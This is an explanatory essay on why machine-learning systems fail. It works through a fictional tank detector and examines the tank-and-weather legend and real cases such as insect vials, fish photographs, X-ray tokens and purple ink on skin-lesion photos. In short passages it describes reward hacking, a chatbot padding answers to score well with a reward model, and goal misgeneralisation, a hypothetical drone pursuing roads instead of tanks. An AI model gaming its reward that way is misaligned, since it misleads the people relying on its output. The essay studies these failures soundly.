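# Distribution shift, spurious correlation, wrong objectives and engineering errors: sorting the well-known AI failure cases by cause

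## What are the four kinds of failure, and how can they be told apart?

In machine learning, engineers build software by collecting examples, choosing a number that measures how well a model does on them, and running a program that adjusts the model until the number improves. They do not write out the rules for the task themselves. Image classifiers, much driving software and today's chatbots are built at least partly this way. These systems sometimes fail in ways that surprise their builders, and writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have collected the failures as evidence.

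The same few cases recur in arguments about alignment risk, the danger that a more capable AI system will competently pursue something its makers did not intend. They include a tank detector that supposedly learned the weather, self-driving cars that hit pedestrians, and language models (the programs behind chatbots) that users can talk out of their refusals. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, tells the tank story as a legend. Writers tend to present the cases as a single phenomenon, a machine that learned a stand-in for what its makers wanted, and to reason from there to alignment risk.

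Whether that reasoning holds depends partly on what went wrong in each case, and four causes recur. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs or conditions in training and those in use. A *spurious correlation* is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Objective misspecification*, or a wrong objective, means that the quantity a system optimises differs from what its makers want. An *engineering error* is a fault in code, configuration, hand-written rules or system design, rather than in what the system learned from data. An invented tank detector, with numbers that readers can check, can illustrate each cause in turn.

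### From photographs to a working detector

Suppose an army wants a program that classifies photographs of open country as "tank" or "no tank". Its engineers photograph tanks and empty ground in equal numbers, and someone labels each picture with the right answer. These labelled pictures are the data. The engineers then choose an objective, the quantity that training will try to raise or lower. Here the objective is the share of right answers, which training tries to raise indirectly by lowering a loss, a penalty for each wrong or uncertain answer. Training makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside the model to lower the average loss over the photographs, an approach called empirical risk minimisation. Programmers then write ordinary code around the finished model to load each photograph, turn the model's output into a word and sound an alarm, and soldiers use the program in the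 field.

This procedure doesn't determine how the model gets from picture to answer. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that infinitely many functions fit any given training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the program finds.

A spurious correlation enters with the data, for instance when photographers happen to photograph the tanks on sunny days. Engineers introduce a wrong objective when they decide what to optimise. Engineering errors are mostly in the surrounding code, although a script that mangles the labels does its damage before training begins. Distribution shift is harder to trace to one step, because it is a difference between the training data and the conditions of deployment. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*,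 a survey of image systems, that it can arise at every phase, from data collection to final use.

### What shifts in a distribution shift

Call the photograph X and its label Y. The joint distribution P(X, Y) records how often each combination of picture and label turns up. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define distribution shift as a difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use:

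P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_use(X, Y)

A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of a label given a picture, and P(X|Y) is the probability of a picture given its label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, sorts shifts by the factor that changes. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same three categories for the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

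In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. Fog would cause a covariate shift for the tank detector, because a photograph of a tank in fog still shows a tank but looks unlike anything in the training set.

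In a *label shift*, the frequencies of the labels, P(Y), change while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, tanks might appear in half the training photographs but only one in a hundred field photographs. If a detector flags 90% of tanks (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of empty scenes (its specificity), 90% of its alarms on the balanced training set are real. Among 1,000 field photographs, 10 show tanks and 990 are empty, so the detector raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, and only about 8% of its alarms are real. Its accuracy is 90% in both settings, so an engineer who tracked only accuracy would miss the change.

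In a *concept shift*, the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), changes. If the army decided to count armoured personnel carriers as tanks, the pictures would stay the same but some of the correct labels would change. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest form of shift to adapt to, since P(Y|X) is what a model of this sort estimates.

The name given to a shift depends on what the analyst counts as the input, X. If X is the whole photograph, fog is a covariate shift. If X is only a crude measurement of outline, fog makes that measurement a worse guide to the label Y, so P(Y|X) changes and the textbook name becomes concept shift. The formal definition of a shift is also very broad. Hardly any system meets exactly the mix of inputs it trained on, so finding that a shift occurred is not enough to explain why something failed.

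### Why training settles on brightness

The detector could now use two cues, the shape of the object and the brightness of the photograph. Shape points to the right answer in 90% of photographs, both in the original shoot and in the field. Brightness matches the label (bright with a tank, dull without) in 98% of photographs from the shoot, because the photographers took the tank pictures on sunny days and returned to photograph the empty ground under cloud. In the field, tanks appear in all weathers, so brightness matches the label only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

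If the two cues err independently, then in 1,000 photographs from the shoot, both are right in 882, both are wrong in 2, only brightness is right in 98, and only shape is right in 18. The cues therefore disagree in 116 photographs, and a training program that lowers the average error will follow brightness in all of them. Shape then affects the model's confidence but never its answer, and the model is 98% accurate on the shoot. A model that went by shape would be 90% accurate there. Training moves away from that model because it is less accurate on the shoot, and training has no information about the field.

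In the field, the brightness detector is right in 500 of 1,000 photographs, no better than chance. The two cues now disagree in half of the photographs, and the detector is wrong in nine out of ten of those.

The usual safeguard, a *held-out test*, does not catch this. Engineers keep some labelled examples out of training and score the model on them afterwards. If they set aside 200 photographs from the same shoot, about four of them will break the link between weather and label. The detector gets those four wrong and scores 98%, and the errors look like ordinary noise. An engineer who compared it with a shape-based rival on this test would wrongly prefer the detector, which scores eight percentage points higher. Held-out testing assumes, as Bell and Wang point out, that the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. The detector's advantage on such examples is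 real. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove for a family of regression models that relying on a spurious cue can improve performance on data like the training data.

Scoring the detector on its worst group of pictures would expose the fault. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) divide a training set into groups by label and attribute together, and look at the error in the worst group. The 1,000 photographs include 490 bright tanks, 490 dull empty scenes, 10 dull tanks and 10 bright empty scenes. The brightness detector gets every picture right in the two large groups and none in the two small ones, so its average accuracy is 98% and its worst-group accuracy is zero. But this score can be calculated only if somebody has thought of brightness and recorded it for each picture. Ye and colleagues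 call the need for such group information a strong assumption, and it is one here because a team that had thought of brightness would probably have photographed some tanks under cloud.

The arithmetic so far shows that brightness is the better predictor in the shoot, which explains why training uses it. But training can also rely on a bad cue when a perfect one is available. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with an artificial task in which each example consists of 300 numbers. One number is the label itself. Another is a shortcut, scaled up tenfold, that matches the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The remaining 298 are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% accuracy in training but stayed below 40% on the test, which is worse than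 guessing.

Puli and colleagues explain that, with the standard loss, training on data of this kind drifts towards the smallest set of weights that classifies every example with some margin. The shortcut's values are ten times larger, so a small weight on it has a large effect. The shortcut points the wrong way in roughly 100 training examples, and the model gets those right by memorising the noise particular to each. Relying on the shortcut and memorising this noise takes less total weight than using the perfect cue. They report the same dependence on the shortcut in neural networks, but their proof covers only the linear model.

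The model may still learn the better cue. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), which includes tests on images of skin cancer, found that models learned robust features whether the bias in training was strong or weak, but used the spurious ones when the test images contained them. Similarly, shape still affects the two-cue detector's confidence, but brightness determines its decision.

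Researchers therefore test for spurious cues by building test sets that break the training association. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to tie the label to some attribute in the training images and test on images where that tie is absent or altered. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In the simpler version, each breed has its own background in 97% of one batch of training pictures and 87% of another, and the test pictures show it against a background that belonged to a different breed. A common image network with ordinary training reached 72% accuracy on the easiest split of this version. It reached 47% on the hardest split, in which pairs of breeds swap pairs of backgrounds. Guessing at random among four breeds gives 25%, so these networks had also learned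 something about the dogs.

### Fog, flipped labels and a bad target

The problem can be fixed if the photographers go back and add pictures of tanks under cloud and empty ground in sunshine. Brightness then no longer predicts the label, so the detector learns to use shape instead, and it is 90% accurate both on pictures from the shoot and in the field. Three other things can still go wrong with it.

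In fog, the shape cue's accuracy drops from 90% to 65%. This is a distribution shift without a spurious cue, since the detector relies on the property its makers intended, but that property is less visible in the photographs. If foggy photographs still contain detail that a model could learn to use, training on them should fix the problem. If 65% is the best anyone could achieve with them, more data won't help, and the army needs an infrared camera. The second case is a *capability failure*, meaning that the system cannot do the task under the conditions it meets.

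Or suppose that the weather is fine but a script reads the label file the wrong way round, so that "tank" becomes "no tank" and the reverse. The model learns shape exactly as before but attaches the wrong word to it, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. If the held-out photographs passed through the same script, the test still shows 90%. This is an engineering error. The model can still tell the two kinds of photograph apart, and swapping the two words at the output restores the 90% without retraining. The error also meets the formal definition of a concept shift, because P(Y|X) in the training file differs from P(Y|X) in the world. However, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) treats corrupted labels separately. It counts random label noise as a condition that varies alongside the shifts, in which some process corrupts an underlying true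 label. Treating a flipped file separately seems sensible too, since more representative photographs would not fix a swapped column.

The last variation involves no fault in the data or the code. Tanks appear in 1% of field photographs, and this time the engineers know it and collect training data with the same 1%. They train for the highest accuracy. Per 1,000 photographs, a detector that always outputs "no tank" is right 990 times, while the shape-based detector, with its 90% sensitivity and specificity, is right 900 times. Training for accuracy therefore produces the detector that never raises an alarm. Now suppose a missed tank does the army 20 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. The detector that never raises an alarm misses 10 tanks, for a total of 200 units. The shape-based detector misses one tank and raises 99 false alarms, for a total of 119. The more harmful detector scores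 nine percentage points higher on accuracy, the objective the engineers chose.

Both detectors can use the same probability estimate. When the shape cue points to a tank, the chance that there is one is 9 in 108, or 8.3%. A detector meant to be right as often as possible should stay silent below 50%. A detector that treats a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm should sound the alarm above 1 in 21, about 4.8%. So the silence comes entirely from the target that the engineers set. A held-out test would not reveal this problem, even if every photograph came from the field, because the test also measures accuracy.

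| What is wrong | Held-out test | In use | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness matches the label in the shoot | 98% | 50% | Photograph both classes in both kinds of light |
| Fog hides the shape | 90% (clear weather) | 65% | Foggy training photographs, or a better sensor |
| A script flips the labels | 90% (same script) | 10% | Correct the script |
| Accuracy is the target, with 1% tanks | 99% | 99%, at a cost of 200 | Optimise cost instead (90%, at a cost of 119) |

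### Three things called a proxy

People can mean three different things when they say a machine "learned a proxy", and much of the confusion over the famous cases comes from switching between these meanings.

A *proxy feature* is an input cue, such as brightness, that a model uses in place of the property its makers meant it to detect. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for such cues in text classifiers, distinguishes the attributes that correlate with the label in the training data from the possibly smaller set that the trained model relies on. Only the attributes in the smaller set are proxy features, since training data can contain many coincidental correlations that the model never uses.

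A *proxy objective* is a measurable target that designers choose in place of what they want. In the last version of the detector, they used accuracy in place of cost. Designers make this substitution before any training, and a model that optimises the target flawlessly does exactly what the engineers specified.

A *proxy goal* is an unintended goal that a trained agent pursues competently. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions. Instead of the detector, we could train a drone by rewarding it for reaching tanks, on a training ground where every tank stands at the end of a road. If the drone then flies skilfully to the ends of roads in new country, passing tanks in the fields, it has a proxy goal, and the failure is called goal misgeneralisation. A photograph classifier can't provide this kind of evidence, because it gives one answer per picture and takes no steps to bring about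 an outcome.

Liu and colleagues come close to merging the first and last of these senses. They propose that if we read "predict the label from the background" as a learned objective, then a classifier's reliance on the background is a failure of inner alignment, meaning a mismatch between the objective a system was trained on and the one it ended up with. This conclusion depends heavily on that reading. The mathematics of the cue is the same either way, but calling the cue an objective adds no evidence that the classifier would plan or persist in pursuit of it.

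The senses can also nest. Chatbot makers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot is trained to score well on those predictions. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) describes reward models that rely on length, bullet points and a confident tone because raters happened to like answers that had them. Those traits are proxy features within the reward model, and the whole reward model is a proxy objective for the chatbot. When the chatbot pads its answers to raise its score, it is *reward hacking*, which means scoring high on a measure by means its designers did not intend.

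### Is a spurious correlation a kind of distribution shift?

Many researchers say yes. Wiles and colleagues list it as the first of three shifts, and their reason is tidy. With one label and one other attribute, the frequency of the label is a sum over values of the attribute:

p(label) = Σ p(label | attribute) p(attribute)

Some shifts change p(attribute), as when red objects are rare or absent in training but common in use. A spurious correlation changes p(label | attribute). In the tank example, the chance that a bright photograph contains a tank falls from 98% in the shoot to 50% in a balanced set of field photographs. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) keeps the three-way scheme. *Change is Hard* (2023) classifies spurious correlation as one of four kinds of subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of groups within the data change. Liu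 and colleagues classify it as one of three main categories of distribution shift.

On another view, the spurious correlation is already in the training set, and a shift only exposes it. Ye and colleagues define it as an association in the training data between a label and an attribute that does not determine the label. *UNMASK* gives a formula that uses only the training data: the probability of the label given the attribute differs from the label's overall probability. On this view, the army's photographs were faulty from the day they were taken, whether or not any soldier ever used the detector.

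Taken literally, each style of definition gives a wrong result in the worked example. The *UNMASK* formula holds for the tank's shape as well as for brightness, since both predict the label, so a person still has to decide which attributes are suspect. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) instead treats spurious correlation as a subtype of shift. It defines core features as those whose distribution for a given label is the same in training and test, and spurious features as those whose distribution differs. Fog changes how the shape cue behaves for a given label, so this definition makes a tank's outline a spurious feature in fog, which can't be the intended meaning.

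Bell and Wang explain why the formulas keep failing. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, produced by chance or a third factor. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed on the subject, only 12 (4%) used "spurious" in a causal sense. The papers more often objected that a correlation does not generalise (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or would not be used by a human (18%), and some gave more than one reason. Bell and Wang give the example of a chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, in which a model for detecting pneumonia had learned to find a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and whose position differs between hospitals. All four objections apply to the token, and they point to different remedies. Bell and Wang also observe that papers that appeal to generalisation rarely specify which new conditions they mean. The objection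 has to refer to a particular range of conditions, because no correlation holds under every conceivable change.

These terms are most useful for sorting failures when they are kept distinct. A spurious correlation is a flaw in the training data, relative to the conditions in which the makers intend to use the system. A proxy feature is what the model learns from that flaw. A distribution shift is the change that makes relying on that feature produce wrong answers. When the change is that a cue no longer goes with the label, *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* has a more exact term, *correlation shift*. The brightness failure involves all of these, while the fog failure involves only a distribution shift. Calling both "distribution shift" is correct, but it leaves out the difference that an engineer most needs to know about.

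### Which repair would have worked?

Symptoms can't distinguish the four kinds of failure, because a detector that is right half the time in the field could have any of several faults. It is more useful to ask which repair would have prevented the failure. Bell and Wang mention a popular account of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. On this account, a step in making the system caused the failure if changing that step, and nothing else, would have prevented it. The possible repairs are to the data, the objective, the code (including its configuration and hand-written rules) or the system's capability (including its sensors).

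If changing the target would have prevented the failure, the objective was wrong. If correcting a script or setting would have prevented it, the cause was an engineering error. If only a more capable system would have helped, it was a capability failure. A failure that could be fixed with different data can point to either a spurious correlation or a distribution shift, depending on what the new data must contain. The tank photographs already included bright and dull pictures but needed them in different pairings with tanks, so the fault was a spurious correlation. They included no pictures of fog, and fixing the fog failure has to start with adding some, so that failure was due to distribution shift.

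An experiment can often replace the thought experiment. Lynch and colleagues test for harmful reliance on a cue by reversing it. If the new photographs show tanks only under cloud and empty ground only in sun, the brightness detector will be wrong almost every time. A detector that has only lost information, as in fog, falls towards 50% accuracy but not below it. Flipped labels also push accuracy below chance, but they do so on all photographs, including the original ones once someone has labelled them correctly.

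The clearest limit of the test is that spurious correlation and shift overlap, because a spurious cue does harm only when conditions change. If the army had used its detector only in places where tanks appear in sunshine, it would have stayed 98% accurate. The failure therefore required both the coincidence in the photographs and the change in the field, and removing either would have prevented it. The army controls its photographs and not the weather, so it makes sense to fix the photographs, but that does not show they were the true cause.

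Data failures and objective failures can also be hard to tell apart. In the version with 1% tanks, the engineers could have kept accuracy as the target and fed the training program each tank photograph 99 times. Tanks and empty scenes would then be equally common in training, and the program would learn to rely on shape, producing the detector that costs 119. This changes the data but has the same effect on the average loss as counting each error on a tank 99 times. Liu and colleagues describe the general method, importance reweighting, which multiplies each training example's penalty by how much more common such examples are in use than in training. When two repairs are the same calculation, the test can't show which part was at fault. One has to ask whether the data misdescribed the world or the objective misdescribed what the makers wanted. The 1% data were accurate, so the fault lay in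 the objective.

Puli and colleagues supply a case that is harder to classify. They fixed shortcut learning on several image and language tasks by changing the loss function, without changing the data. Their new losses push the model towards equal confidence on all examples, which discourages it from combining the shortcut with memorised noise. By the repair test, the fault in those tasks lies partly in the training method, which none of the four kinds covers. The remedy suits tasks in which some reliable cue predicts the label perfectly. In the army's photographs, brightness predicts the label better than shape does, so a push towards equal confidence would not make the model favour shape.

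Capability poses a different problem for the test, because enough of it would fix nearly any failure. If the detector could read shape correctly in 99% of photographs, shape would be a better predictor than brightness even in the shoot, the two-cue model would follow shape whenever the cues disagreed, and the coincidence of the weather would not matter. But it would be odd to conclude that the original failure was one of capability, so we should classify each failure by the smallest change that would have prevented it.

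Some failures need more than one repair. Suppose the army's detector has both the brightness problem and the flipped labels, and is right 50% of the time in the field. Correcting the script alone leaves accuracy at 50%, because brightness is uninformative whichever way round the labels are. Rebalancing the photographs alone lowers accuracy to 10%, because the model then learns shape with the labels reversed. Making both repairs raises it to 90%. In other cases, any one of several repairs would have been enough, as when a poor detector, an inattentive operator and a missing alarm all had to coincide for anyone to be harmed. This pattern is characteristic of a *system failure*, in which the harm arises from how components, operators and organisation interact and no single part is sufficient to cause it. When many different repairs would each have worked, readers should be wary of any account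 that blames a single cause.

Fokoué would object to this classification. He argues that hallucination in language models (confident false statements), reward hacking and failure under distribution shift are all forms of "causal blindness", an inability to tell correlation from causation, and that the statistics of causal inference offers a remedy for each. The argument has some merit, since brightness and bullet points were both correlated with what mattered, and both correlations failed. But he would adjust the reward to treat hallucination, assign response formats at random to isolate the effect of quality in reward hacking, and train across several environments at once to handle distribution shift. An engineer with a failing system would still need to know which remedy to apply. The theory also doesn't cover the swapped label file, because that failure happened when somebody read a column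 backwards.

The test also assumes that somebody knows what the makers wanted. The silent detector counts as a failure because a missed tank is considered 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The two detectors are equally good when the ratio is 11, and below that the silent one is better. If an army considered a missed tank only 10 times as bad, the same silent detector, trained on the same photographs towards the same target, would already be the right one and need no repair.

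## Did a neural network really learn the weather instead of tanks?

The detector in the worked example is fictional, and the famous one it is based on very likely is too, although that story grew out of real military research in the early 1960s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, told one of the best-known versions in 2008. In his version, the US Army wants software that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and use half of each set to train a neural network, a model that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. The network classifies all of the other 100 photographs correctly. The researchers hand it to the Pentagon, which soon returns it, complaining that the network did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks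 on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned only to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

Yudkowsky warned that he had never found an original source for the tank story. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen looked for one, collected more than twenty retellings, and concluded that the events did not happen as people usually tell them.

### From a question to a legend

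The oldest piece of the story is a comment from the audience at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that the story came from him. He recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier where a speaker showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the net had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not claim that anybody had checked this. Branwen reasons that Fredkin would have heard about a confirmation, because he was well connected in a small field, and would have mentioned it.

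Branwen thinks the talk was about work at the Philco Corporation in Pennsylvania. *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) describes a two-level procedure for detecting complex targets in aerial photographs. A set of functions first makes sub-decisions about features of small areas of the picture, and further units then weigh them. In 1991, Kanal wrote that the method had worked well enough on tanks for the Army agency sponsoring it to classify the final reports. The funding his group expected then went to a group working on an optical technique. According to Branwen, neither the paper nor Kanal's recollections mention a failure.

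The Philco group also processed its photographs in a way that should have defeated a brightness detector. It reduced them to black and white with the help of an operation called the Laplacian, which compares each point with its neighbours. If I(x, y) is the brightness at a point, a simple digital version is:

L(x, y) = I(x+1, y) + I(x−1, y) + I(x, y+1) + I(x, y−1) − 4 I(x, y)

Suppose a sunny day makes every point brighter by the same amount, c. The four neighbours add 4c and the last term subtracts 4c, so L stays the same. The Laplacian mostly preserves edges. Branwen quotes a 1962 report on the group's preliminary studies, in which the researchers noted that the Laplacian removes the absolute scale of brightness.

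This is good evidence that the classifier didn't use brightness, but weaker evidence that it didn't use shadows. Sunshine casts sharp-edged shadows, and an operation that keeps edges keeps those too. The only evidence against shadows is Branwen's observation that the group seems to have taken its photographs under similar lighting. He also found the paper's account of the Laplacian step somewhat opaque, and he says only that it isn't clear to him that the classifier could have used overall brightness.

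The link between Philco and the Los Angeles talk is an inference too. Fredkin remembered a random net that could be trained, whereas Kanal wrote that his group had estimated its weights statistically instead of training them step by step. Others besides Philco also worked on the problem. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a declassified report on screening reconnaissance photographs, describes experiments in which an adaptive program had to separate tanks from background. The report is probably too late to be the work Fredkin heard about, but it weakens Branwen's argument, which relies partly on the apparent scarcity of other tank projects. If the speaker came from another group, we can't use Philco's preprocessing to infer what his net had learned.

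The story was in print in its familiar form by 1992, when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI, used it in their article *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. A LessWrong reader, in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, could find nothing earlier. A similar story had appeared on television in the BBC's *The Machine that Changed the World* (1992), in an episode that Branwen dates to November 1991. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), noticed that the Dreyfus article calls the tale a "legend", while Hubert Dreyfus's 1992 book repeats it almost word for word without that warning. Neither the article nor the book gives a source.

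People retold Fredkin's suggestion as a finding, and the AI Incident Database now lists the legend as Incident 29, under *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011). One of the three supporting reports is an extract from Branwen's page. Any count of the database's entries therefore includes a failure that probably never occurred.

In 2015 Kaufman gave three reasons to doubt the story: even its earliest tellers called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, people enjoy feeling superior to experts, and nobody from the supposed project had ever come forward. He had also assumed that such work could only have started in the 1980s, but he withdrew that part of his argument two years later, after a commenter showed him Kanal and Randall's paper. Branwen adds that the citations lead back only to relatively recent writers such as Dreyfus. The tellers also disagree about the decade, the country, the camera,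 and even whether the tanks stood in sun or under cloud.

The missing paperwork is weaker evidence against the story than it looks, because the Army classified Kanal's reports and could have hidden a failure along with them. Still, for the full story to be true, someone must have revealed that the network had learned the weather, and nobody telling the story has named the project or the person who noticed. The verdict "probably never happened" seems right for the version with the Pentagon trial. It is unknown whether the network in Los Angeles was relying on brightness.

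### The versions describe different faults

The retellings also disagree about what went wrong, which matters more than the date for sorting failures. In Fraser's *Neural Network Follies* (1998), the network passes one test and fails another, as it does in the Dreyfus article. Branwen's collection also includes books by Andrew Ilachinski (2001) and Blay Whitby (2012), a 2002 lecture at Rice University, and a 2011 recording of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

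| Teller | Difference between the two sets of pictures | How the fault came out |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus | Tanks in sun, empty woods under cloud | Passed on held-out pictures, failed on new ones from the same woods |
| Fraser | Tanks under cloud, trees alone in sun | Passed on held-out pictures, failed on a newly commissioned set |
| Ilachinski | Cloud and shadow, or time of day | Failed on images outside the training set |
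| Rice lecture | Friendly tanks in flattering photographs, enemy tanks in blurred spy photographs | Failed in a trial with real tanks |
| Minsky | Two rolls of film, developed differently | Researchers noticed within hours |
| Whitby | Morning shadows with tanks, afternoon shadows without | Answered "tank" when a dune hid the tank completely |

The Dreyfus and Fraser versions are internally consistent. A network that guessed would classify 100 held-out photographs correctly about once in 10^30 attempts, so a network that did so had learned a pattern that held across the whole shoot. In both versions, the network used weather as a proxy feature for tanks because of a spurious correlation in the original photographs. It failed after a distribution shift, because the new photographs lacked that correlation.

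Ilachinski's version is harder to interpret. His network does no better than chance on images outside its training set, but he doesn't say where those images came from. If they came from the original shoot, the weather can't explain the failure, because a network that detected weather would still have scored well. The more likely fault would then be *overfitting*, in which a model memorises details of its training examples that don't carry over even to similar ones. More photographs from the same days would help prevent overfitting but wouldn't stop a network from relying on the weather. Branwen notes that some people who tell the story don't realise these are different problems.

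Whitby's hidden tank amounts to a neat experiment. It removes the object and leaves the cue in place, and the answer doesn't change.

The legend remains plausible because the coincidence it depends on would not be rare. The researchers have 200 photographs, but if they photographed the tanks on one day and the trees without tanks on another, they sampled the weather only twice. If sun and cloud are equally likely each day, the weather will perfectly separate the two sets of photographs in half of all such shoots, however many pictures they take. Spreading the work over 20 days, ten for each class, would cut that chance to about one in half a million. Any other difference between the two days, such as wet ground or a new roll of film, would separate the photographs equally well.

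### Dogs, insects, fish and X-rays

The closest real counterpart to the tank detector was a Soviet programme in the Second World War that trained dogs to seek out tanks. The dogs practised on Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while German tanks ran on petrol. In battle the dogs went for Soviet tanks instead of German ones, apparently because they recognised the smell of the fuel. Branwen gives this as one of several reasons the programme failed. Every tank in training smelled of diesel, and only practice on petrol-driven tanks could have broken the link between the smell and the target.

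Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, describes a case much closer to the story, in which he admits making the same mistake. His group wanted a classifier for 54 classes of insect. The specimens sat in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The trained classifier performed surprisingly well, but a saliency map, a picture of which parts of an image influence the model's answer, showed that it relied on the bubbles and not the insects. Dietterich advises randomising even when you don't know what you are controlling for. If the students had photographed the vials in random order, the bubbles would have carried no information about the class. That repair needs no better model or different objective, so by the repair test this is a spurious correlation. The account, which Branwen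 reproduces, gives no accuracy figures, but it is first-hand and explains how Dietterich found the error.

A similar cue appeared in a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The task was to identify fish in photographs from fishing boats, and the boat in the picture was enough to predict the type of fish. Gidi Shperber reported in 2017 that a standard image network solved the problem almost immediately but then failed on the new photographs in the contest's validation set.

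Such links arise in medical images even when the photographer is careful, because hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment. The metal token in Zech and colleagues' chest X-ray study, mentioned earlier, is one example. In 2017, Dan Piponi described another from his own work, in which a diagnostic network used the annotations on X-rays to identify the hospital that had sent them. This was a clue to the diagnosis because hospitals specialise in different injuries.

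A model can predict pneumonia better than chance just by recognising which hospital a scan came from. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of scans, and 30% of patients at the first have pneumonia but only 2% at the second. A model that uses only the hospital gives everyone at the first the same high score and everyone at the second the same low score. If we pick one sick and one healthy patient at random from the pooled scans, it ranks the sick one higher 76% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, or at a third one it can't recognise, the figure is 50%. A held-out test on the pooled scans would give the 76% figure.

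In one disputed case, nobody has established which cue the model used. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, trained networks to tell criminals from other people by their identity photographs. After harsh criticism, they explained that the criminals' pictures were government-issued, while most of the others came from the websites of organisations such as law firms. As in the Rice lecture, each class had a different kind of photograph. Branwen is highly sceptical of the result, but he knew of no direct replication. The suspicion about Wu and Zhang's network is therefore much like Fredkin's about the tank net, reasonable but untested.

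### The husky classifier that was bad on purpose

Another favourite example, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, did exist. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) built it for *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, the paper that introduced LIME, a method for showing which parts of an input drove a model's prediction. But as Branwen points out, they deliberately trained it to be bad, to find out whether people could spot a faulty model and whether LIME would help.

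After seeing the explanations, almost all the participants identified the snow as the cue, with much more certainty than before, and their trust in the classifier dropped substantially. The experiment is evidence of how explanations affect the people who read them, but it can't show how often ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on snow, because Ribeiro and colleagues made sure that theirs would.

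By 2017 the writer Evgeniy Nikolaychuk was citing the classifier as a network that had learned the wrong thing by accident. Fredkin's question suffered a similar omission, but the original paper on the classifier is easy to find, and its authors plainly explain what they did.

### Rulers and purple ink

Two cases involving skin-cancer classifiers are harder to categorize. Dermatologists tend to measure lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often in photographs of cancers than in photographs of harmless moles. Press coverage of a classifier by Esteva and colleagues reported that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Some doctors also circle or highlight suspicious lesions with a purple marker. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial network, Moleanalyzer-Pro, on photographs of the same lesions with and without the ink, and found that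 the ink raised the network's estimated probability of cancer.

The ink comparison is a strong design because the lesion stays the same and only the cue changes. It shows that the network responds to ink, but not whether that is a fault. Branwen observes that the usual training collections already include inked lesions, and that ink carries real information about the patient because it is a sign of a doctor's concern. A network that uses it might be more accurate in a clinic where doctors keep marking the lesions that worry them. He would want a field trial in several hospitals that followed up every case to see which lesions were malignant. He makes a similar point about the ruler, since dermatologists are unlikely to stop measuring worrying lesions. Esteva and colleagues' network also performed well on independent test sets.

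The answer depends on where people use the tool. Moles that patients photograph at home have no ink markings, so a network that has learned to associate ink with cancer may classify cancerous moles as benign. As in the tank story, distribution shift would expose the network's reliance on a proxy feature.

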